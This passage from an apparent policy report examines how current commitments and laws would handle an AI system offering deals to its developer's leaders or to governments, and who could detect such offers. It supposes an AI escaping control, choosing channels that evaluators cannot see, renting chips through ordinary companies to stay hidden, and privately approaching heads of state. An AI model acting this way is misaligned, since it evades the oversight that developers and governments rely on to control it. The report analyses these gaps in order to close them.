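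Earlier joint promises are broader but vaguer. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu, each promised to define the risks it would not accept and to hold back any model it could not keep within those limits. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A company could report an AI's offer under that agreement, but might keep quiet if the offer was attractive.

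Laws on incident reporting mostly concern harm that has already happened. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or the disruption of critical infrastructure. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. If a model openly proposed a deal to its developer's chief executive, the developer might not have to report it under either law, because the model would have harmed and deceived nobody.

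Governments have promised each other even less. The closest precedent may be a November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi, the leaders of rival states, agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these commitments specifically covers an offer from an AI, or requires a government that receives one to tell the others.

### Who could detect an offer

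While the AI still runs on the developer's computers, the developer is best placed to detect an offer because it can search the AI's messages and actions. That gives little protection against an offer to the developer's own leaders. Evaluators with access to internal systems might still find such an offer, and METR could notice if models at Anthropic and OpenAI made similar proposals. But a few evaluators cannot read everything, and an AI that knew about them would have reason to use a channel they couldn't see.

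After an escape, cloud companies could look for customers who rented large numbers of chips for no obvious purpose. But the AI could rent through an ordinary company, and a supplier can't refuse to deal with an AI if it doesn't know the customer is one. Power companies and satellites could reveal a large new site but not who was using it. Cottier and Bye had to estimate Horinger's capacity from its cooling equipment, and Epoch AI's database of 86 sites covers only about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

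Even very large objects are hard to track across borders. In June 2026 the Trump administration told ASML it feared that one of the company's most advanced chipmaking machines had reached China (Chen, *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China*, 2026). ASML replied that this was impossible (TechSpot, *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, 2026). These EUV machines weigh more than 100 tonnes each, and ASML has sold only a few hundred. Chips are far easier to hide. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2024.

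Offers to governments would be the hardest to detect. Intelligence agencies might intercept one, but they would probably keep it secret to protect their sources, or because their own government wanted to make a deal first. If an AI approached a head of state privately, the other members might learn of it only when that country began to behave differently.
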